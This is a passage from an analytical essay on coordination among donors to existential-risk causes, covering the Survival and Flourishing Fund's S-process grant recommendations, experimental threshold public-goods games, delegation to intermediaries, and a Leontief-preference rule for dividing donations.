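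| Organisation | Recommended in the round | From the next $5 million | From the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $364,000 | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| METR, which tests advanced AI models | $204,000 | $0 | $120,000 |

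A donor can use these figures more easily than a set of separate appeals. An appeal gives the total that an organisation's director chose to ask for. Here, people who had looked at more than a hundred applicants estimated where further money should go after the round's own grants, and they made the estimates on the same date using the same procedure. The figures also indicate when a donor should stop giving to one organisation. Someone with $1 million who trusts the recommenders has little reason to give it all to the Center for AI Safety, since the simulation allocates the Center only $640,000 of the next $10 million.

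Benjamin Todd, a Main Track recommender in 2024 who argued for funding what Good Ventures left out, warned that the list "isn't super reliable" because the recommenders had put less effort into thinking about this margin (Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*). The list comes from the parts of the curves that had the least effect on grants. Zvi's experience in 2021 helps to explain why those parts got less thought. As the deadline approached, recommenders concentrated on curves that could still change a grant and did not think carefully about the rest.

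The results also differ from Todd's view that SecureBio should have received much more. In the simulation, SecureBio and SecureDNA, a project it hosts, received nothing from the next $5 million and about $210,000 between them from the next $10 million. A donor who follows the list accepts the combined judgement of twelve people, weighted by how much the funder trusts each of them, and could reasonably prefer the judgement of whoever among them knows most about biosecurity.

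The published amounts for the first $5 million add up to about $2.9 million. Much of the rest probably consisted of increases too small to list. Some of the zeros may be small increases too, so a zero doesn't show that an organisation had no use for more money.

The list can't stop its readers from duplicating each other's gifts either. If five donors each give MATS the $220,000 it would have received from the next $5 million, MATS gets $1.1 million. The fund asks anyone who makes a significant gift after reading the list to get in touch, but donors who read the list a month later won't see what others have given since.

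The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) repeated the exercise with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR would have received $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. The second figure is less reliable because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders extended only $5 million beyond the actual budget, so the program had to extrapolate how he would have divided the other $10 million.

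### Problems that Zvi found as a recommender

In 2021 recommenders described the value of each additional dollar to an applicant as a curve, set by three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between those points. By default the curve was a straight line, which favoured large requests. Suppose one applicant asks for $100,000 and another for $1 million, their first dollars are equally valuable, and a recommender accepts each request as the point where more money becomes useless. If the recommender stops giving once the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, the smaller request gets $50,000 and the larger $500,000.

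Money was also plentiful in that round. Any recommender with the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good applicants. An organisation that was clearly good enough could therefore expect to receive roughly as much as it could plausibly spend, and asking for more helped it more than being better than its rivals. Zvi published this as advice to applicants. In 2024 he saw many organisations request far more than they had ever spent, and he had to adjust his ratings to avoid rewarding those requests.

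By then the fund had changed the curves so that recommenders could join several straight lines, putting a very high value on an applicant's first $100,000 and almost none on anything beyond it. Zvi thought this made the problem much easier to correct. He still guessed that asking for somewhat more would help applicants on average, though he knew it had backfired with at least one recommender.

The fund's recommenders were still short of time. The fund had more than twice as many applicants in 2024 as in 2021, but each recommender had about the same amount of time to assess them. Zvi had well over 100 to consider and about $1 million to direct. He read most applications once and looked at a few of the linked documents. He made enquiries about some applicants or arranged a call, which rarely lasted more than an hour. If he didn't soon find a strong reason to fund an applicant, he moved on,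 because he already had more excellent candidates than he could fund.

This favoured people he or his contacts already knew. He was most confident when someone he trusted ran or vouched for a project, or when he could check a major achievement himself. He tried to correct for this but doubted he had done enough, and he apologised to outsiders whose projects might have convinced him if he had investigated them further. He had seen a similar pattern in 2021, when by his count most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. Close connections did not always help, though. A conflict of interest prevented him from funding Lightcone that year, which he believed cost it a decent amount of money.

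Speculation grants filter out weak applications before the recommenders start reading, which Zvi thought had raised the average quality considerably. They also reach most organisations within a month of approval. A speculation grant might therefore let the hypothetical institute with five months of money left keep its staff through a round that takes six to eight months. In 2024, about $4 million of the $19 million the round recommended had already gone out as speculation grants.

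An unknown applicant now has to convince a speculation granter before most recommenders will look at the application. Recommenders can add an application that has no such grant, but rarely do. Speculation granters also decide quickly and rely on their own judgement, so they may favour familiar names for the same reasons Zvi did. He recommended applying anyway, because an application takes little work compared with the possible grant.

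The separate tracks made it harder for recommenders to share the work. In 2024, Zvi could compare assessments with only two other recommenders, while the six on the Main Track talked among themselves. He gave low priority to programmes that recruit and train people because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He was right about at least one, MATS, which received its entire $639,000 from the Main Track. If all twelve recommenders had made the same guess, such programmes would have received very little.

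Recommenders also had to guess what funders outside the round would do. Zvi gave METR little because its needs were growing quickly and he thought it could find money elsewhere. He also preferred to support work that other funders would struggle to assess. The program could adjust for what other recommenders gave, but not for what Open Philanthropy gave, because it had no curve for that funder.

### Delegating the choice to a fund

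A donor who can't take part in such a round can still leave the choice to a fund. This avoids delay and duplication because one manager sees all the money. If Alice and Bob from the earlier example each give a manager $100,000, the favourite gets the $100,000 it needs, and neither donor can hold out for the other to pay. The manager must then settle their disagreement over the remaining $100,000. Alice counts another 600 units of good if it goes to her second choice, but only 200 if it goes to Bob's.

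The S-process gives large donors more control because each funder can draw a separate curve for each recommender. In the second round of 2021, when Tallinn and Jed McCaleb were both funders, the most trusted recommender directed about twice as much money as the least trusted. Donors who disagree can therefore share the cost of evaluating a hundred applicants without relying on the same manager. A donor with $5,000 has no such influence over a pooled fund and can only choose a different one.

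Recommenders sometimes delegate as well. In the 2024 round they recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, all of which make grants or advise other donors. Delegating may be the best way to reach individuals who need small sums, because Zvi and his colleagues had no time to look for them. It also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad grant.

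### Whether the process improves the grants

The S-process clearly directs money to particular organisations after comparing them, whereas none of the public threads could be shown to do so. Nobody seems to have tested whether its grants do more good than those the same recommenders would have made with separate budgets. Tallinn kept using it and raised the amounts, which suggests that he expects it to work well, but he has no better measure of reduced existential risk than anyone else.

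Speculation grants allow a limited comparison of individual and group judgement, because an individual approves them and the recommenders later assess the same applicants. In 2024 speculation grants exceeded the recommended amounts by about $850,000. More than half of the excess went to one laboratory at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 before the recommenders settled on $32,000. The fund uses the recommenders' opinions to decide how much money each speculation granter gets next time, so it treats the group's later judgement as the better one. This is reasonable because the group has more time and can hear objections. But a low recommendation can also mean that the recommenders had better uses for limited money, so the $480,000 may still have been well spent.

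Recommenders may publish their own initial and final curves. If enough of them did, someone could run the program on both sets and see how much the discussions had changed the grants. To find out whether the changes were improvements, people who didn't know which set had produced which grants would have to judge the organisations' work several years later.

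## What experiments and formal models show about donor coordination

In a laboratory, economists can compare giving with and without a public discussion, while controlling how many projects compete, what each is worth and what the donors know. Nobody can rerun a real year of existential-risk giving to make the same comparison.

### A game in which projects need a minimum sum

The usual experiment is a *threshold public-goods game*. Each player receives some money and can keep it or give it to a project that benefits the whole group, including those who give nothing. The project produces nothing unless total gifts reach a set sum. The game crudely models an institute that must raise a whole salary before it can hire anyone.

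Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, used this game to study competing projects. At the University of Bologna, 240 people, mostly undergraduates, played in fixed groups of four for 12 rounds. Everyone received 55 tokens a round. A token was worth 2 points to anyone who kept it. A project needed 132 tokens, or 60% of the group's money. If it got them, every member earned 1 point for each token in the project plus a bonus, usually 30 points. If it fell short, the givers lost their tokens. These rules lead to the following results in a single round:

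| What the four members do | Points earned |
|---|---|
| All keep everything | 110 each |
| All give 33 to the same project | 206 each |
| Two give 33 to one project, two give 33 to another | 44 each |
| Three give 33 to one project, the fourth gives nothing | 44 for each giver, 110 for the fourth |
| Three give 44 to one project, the fourth gives nothing | 184 for each giver, 272 for the fourth |

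A group can therefore fail because someone holds back, or because everyone gives generously to different projects. Existential-risk donors face both dangers, though most have already decided to give the money away. For them, funding a second choice that the other donors don't value, as Alice and Bob did, is like keeping a token.

### When several projects compete

Corazzini and colleagues ran five versions of the game with 12 groups each. One version had a single project, while the others had four projects but gave each group only enough tokens to fund one. A round counted as a success if any project reached 132 tokens.

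| Projects available | Success in first round | Success over all rounds | Average points per person per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 81% | 189 |
| Four, one better than the rest | 75% | 81% | 188 |
| Four equal, one suggested at random | 58% | 63% | 166 |
| Four equal | 0% | 48% | 143 |
| Four, one worse than the rest | 0% | 38% | 130 |

With four equal projects, none of the 12 groups funded anything in the first round. The extra choices also discouraged giving. The average gift over all rounds was 28 tokens, compared with 37 when there was only one project, and about four times as many people gave nothing.

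When one project carried a bonus of 30 points and the other three carried 20, groups did as well as if they had no choice to make. Research that identifies the best organisation may therefore help donors coordinate, as well as helping each of them choose better. Donors who trust the same review will tend to give to the same organisation, which helps if it needs a minimum sum to hire or survive. If it doesn't, their gifts may duplicate one another.

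In the last version, three projects paid a bonus of 40 points and the fourth paid 30. Because the fourth was visibly different, a group could have settled on it without any discussion, and each member would have given up only 10 points. Most people tried for the 40-point projects instead, could not agree on which to fund, and earned 130 points a round. Groups that had only the 30-point project earned 189. A donor who always picks the organisation with the highest value can therefore do worse than one who accepts a slightly worse organisation that others will also support. The next-dollar rule avoids this mistake only if the donor considers where others will give, as someone deciding whether to answer Lightcone's appeal would have to do.

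The success rates themselves may not apply to real fundraising. In an earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker with a single project, groups succeeded 31% of the time when the threshold was 44% of their money, and 15% of the time when it was all of their money. Corazzini and colleagues suspect that their groups did better because of the large bonus. Their groups also lost any money they gave to a project that failed. The researchers expected people to keep trying for longer if that money were refunded, which is what the volunteer who suggested conditional pledges to grantmaking.ai wanted.

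More money did not solve the problem either. In an additional version with 48 people, everyone received 220 tokens a round, so each group could afford all four equal projects and any one member could pay for a project alone. Groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. On average they gave about 44% of their tokens, almost enough for three projects. Members had little reason to pay for a project alone, because it cost them 264 points and returned them only 162. That reason doesn't apply to a foundation that cares about existential risk, since it also counts the benefits to everyone else.

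The laboratory experiments also had real thresholds, which every participant knew. Lightcone's need for at least $1.4 million to stay open is close to such a threshold. But most institutes can shrink by one researcher at a time, so donors who spread their gifts too thinly still fund some work.

### Suggestions and visible gifts

The players in this experiment chose independently at computer terminals and could not discuss their plans. But two features of the game resemble parts of the regular discussion that the LessWrong commenter proposed in 2014.

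In the version with a random suggestion, the computer picked one of four equal projects and suggested it to all four members of a group. Members didn't have to follow the suggestion, and it contained no information about quality. In the first round, 7 of the 12 groups with a suggestion succeeded, while no group without one did. The advantage later shrank. Over all 12 rounds, the success rate was 63% with a suggestion and 48% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few groups.

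A funding crunch may work similarly. Everyone can see which institute is about to close, so donors who follow the gap-and-crunch rule may converge on it without negotiating, even if they learn nothing about its work from the shortage. This supports the crunch half of the rule more than the gap half, because an institute in a crunch often needs a minimum sum to survive. But in the laboratory, people mostly ignored the project that stood out when it was slightly worse than the others, so donors who see a shortage as a sign of weakness may ignore the institute too.

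After every round, the computer also showed players how much each project had received in total. Groups with four equal projects succeeded in 27% of the first four rounds, 60% of the next four and 56% of the last four. Many groups apparently learned to settle on one project without talking to each other. Every version of the experiment included this feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

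Donors who give once a year would learn much more slowly. If they needed five rounds to find a common project, an institute with five months of money would close long before then. Publishing past grants, as Manifund does, is therefore a poor substitute for sharing plans before donors give. But donors' stated plans are less reliable than a computer's suggestion, because the giver's dilemma gives donors a reason to understate what they plan to give.

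These problems matter less for very small gifts. Corazzini and colleagues discuss an experiment by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd in which people could keep one euro or give it to a charity on a list. A longer list did not reduce giving. One euro would not decide whether a major charity survived, so donors did not need to guess what others would do. Someone giving $30 to FHI in 2014 was in a similar position.

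### Donors who disagree about the best project

In these games, all four members earned the same from a successful project and knew what it was worth, whereas existential-risk donors disagree about which organisations do good at all. A later experiment, *Coordinated selection of collective action* (Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024), came closer to this by studying groups whose members preferred to work together but could disagree about which initiative was best. *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, a related paper by the same researchers, reports that groups whose members differed in wealth and preferences tended to focus on the wealthiest member's favourite and to succeed in funding it.

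Nobody had to bribe or deceive the others to produce this result. If a project needs several donors, the richest donor's favourite is an obvious one to agree on, because that person can supply the most money. Coefficient Giving might have a similar influence in a discussion among existential-risk donors. The others might mainly learn what it intends to fund, and then fund the same projects.

If a large donor will fill whatever funding gap is left, other donors should usually not give to the same organisations. Joining in makes sense mainly when the large donor needs help, for instance because it limits its share of an organisation's budget. The wealthiest member of a laboratory group is also not very comparable to a foundation with specialist staff, because other donors may follow the foundation out of trust in its research rather than because they need its money.

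### Giving through an intermediary

An intermediary can spare donors from guessing where others will give. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested this with 432 people in groups of four playing 12 rounds. The main versions had 12 projects, each needing 132 tokens. Four projects gave a bonus of 30 points and eight gave 20.

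The researchers compared three arrangements, with 18 groups in each:

- Members gave directly to projects.
- Three members could transfer tokens to the fourth, who could pass them on to projects or keep them.
- Three members could transfer tokens to the fourth, who had to pass on their full value to projects.

Another 18 groups played each arrangement with only one project, so the researchers could separate the effect of having an intermediary from that of having many choices.

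An intermediary increased project success and earnings only when a rule required the money to go to projects. Without that rule, people gave less than they did with no intermediary, and fewer projects succeeded. The intermediary could still have used the money well, and had some reason to, because the others could stop giving in the next round. But givers who had worried only about choosing different projects from one another now also had to worry about whether their money would reach any project.

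The researchers meant the unrestricted intermediary to represent a thief, an organisation that uses donations to raise salaries or hire more staff, or one that funds work its donors did not have in mind. The S-process gives large donors strong protection against such uses of their money, because they make the final decision on each grant. A donor to a pooled fund has to rely on the fund's stated purpose, its past grants and charity law.

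Such promises protect existential-risk donors less than the laboratory rule protected the players. In the experiment, every project that reached its threshold benefited everyone, and choosing a 20-point project instead of a 30-point one reduced each member's payoff by only 10 points. A fund manager can keep every promise and still support an advocacy group that one of the donors thinks will make catastrophe more likely. The players also learned the results at the end of each round, whereas a donor may wait years to find out whether a grant did any good, or may never find out.

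The experiment therefore supports delegation mainly among donors who agree on what counts as a good grant and lack only the time or information to choose one. Donors with different aims need a way to divide their money that takes each donor's aims into account.

### A rule for dividing money between complementary projects

*Balanced Donor Coordination* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) looks for a method for allocating donations that falls between two extremes. Donors who choose separately keep control of their money but may coordinate badly, while a central body that collects the money and chooses for them may be more efficient but can ignore what individual donors want.

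The method is for donors who want several charities to grow together. Each donor gives a weight to every charity they care about. The amount each charity receives is divided by its weight, and the lowest result is the donor's score. Economists call preferences of this kind *Leontief preferences*. For example, a donor might give an AI institute a weight of 2 and a biosecurity laboratory a weight of 1. If the institute receives $80,000 and the laboratory $30,000, the results are 40,000 and 30,000, so the score is 30,000. Giving the institute more money would not raise the score unless the laboratory also received more.

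Suppose Nadia and Paul each have $90,000 to donate. Nadia cares equally about an AI institute and a biosecurity laboratory. Paul cares equally about the laboratory and a nuclear-security group. If neither knows the other's plans, each splits the money evenly between their two charities, so the laboratory gets $90,000 and the other two get $45,000 each. The table shows them then taking turns to revise their splits, each after seeing the other's.

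| Step | AI institute | Biosecurity laboratory | Nuclear group | Nadia's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide their money evenly | $45,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Paul revises | $45,000 | $67,500 | $67,500 | 45,000 | 67,500 |
| Nadia revises | $56,250 | $56,250 | $67,500 | 56,250 | 56,250 |
| Paul revises again | $56,250 | $61,875 | $61,875 | 56,250 | 61,875 |
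| After many revisions | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

In the end, each donor gives $30,000 to the laboratory and $60,000 to the charity that only that donor supports. Both are better off than when they gave separately, and neither can gain by moving money. If Nadia shifts $1,000 from the laboratory to the AI institute, the laboratory's funding falls to $59,000, and so does her score.

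They have also split the cost of their shared favourite evenly, which Karnofsky thought ideal for donors in the giver's dilemma. They didn't have to negotiate this, because each only had to see what the other was giving and respond.

The final version of the paper, *Coordinating charitable donations with Leontief preferences* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in December 2025. It proves several properties of this division for any number of donors with such preferences:

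- Responding to one another's gifts in this way leads to the equilibrium division.
- No group of donors can gain by misstating their preferences together.
- The division maximises *Nash welfare*, which for donors with equal budgets means the product of their scores. In the example the product rises from 45,000 × 45,000 to 60,000 × 60,000.
- It is the only *Lindahl equilibrium*, a division in which each donor pays a personal share of every charity's cost and, at those shares, would choose exactly the amounts that the charities receive. Nadia and Paul each pay half the cost of the laboratory.

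The guarantee of honesty is the most surprising of these, given how much trouble GiveWell had with donors who might hide their plans. Suppose Nadia claims to care only about AI, hoping that Paul will pay for the laboratory. The method then sends all her money to the AI institute and splits Paul's equally between his two charities. The laboratory receives $45,000, and Nadia's true score falls from 60,000 to 45,000. Hiding her support for the laboratory doesn't help her, because Paul also needs money for the nuclear group.

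This result depends on the charities being complements. Brandt and colleagues give the example of charities that meet different needs, such as protecting animals and providing healthcare. Donors who want a balance of work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war have somewhat similar preferences. They have some reason to want balance, since humanity must survive all three risks.

But Leontief preferences are too strong an assumption even there. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and, independently, a 97% chance of surviving engineered pandemics, so its chance of surviving both is about 87%. If AI work raises the first figure to 95%, the chance of surviving both rises to about 92%, without any change in biosecurity. A donor with Leontief preferences who thought biosecurity was already the worse-funded of the two would place no value on this improvement.

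The assumption fits even less well when donors choose between MIRI and FHI, or between two groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A donor who thinks one group would do much more with the next dollar has no reason to keep the other growing at the same rate. Alice and Bob are in a similar position, since each is content for the other's second choice to receive nothing. The proof of honesty doesn't apply to them, and either could still gain by pretending not to care about the favourite.

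The method also takes each donor's weights as given. If Nadia values the AI institute as much as the laboratory because she has misjudged the institute's work, the method will divide her money efficiently according to the wrong weights. A discussion before she states her weights might correct her, provided someone taking part knows better and has no reason to mislead her.
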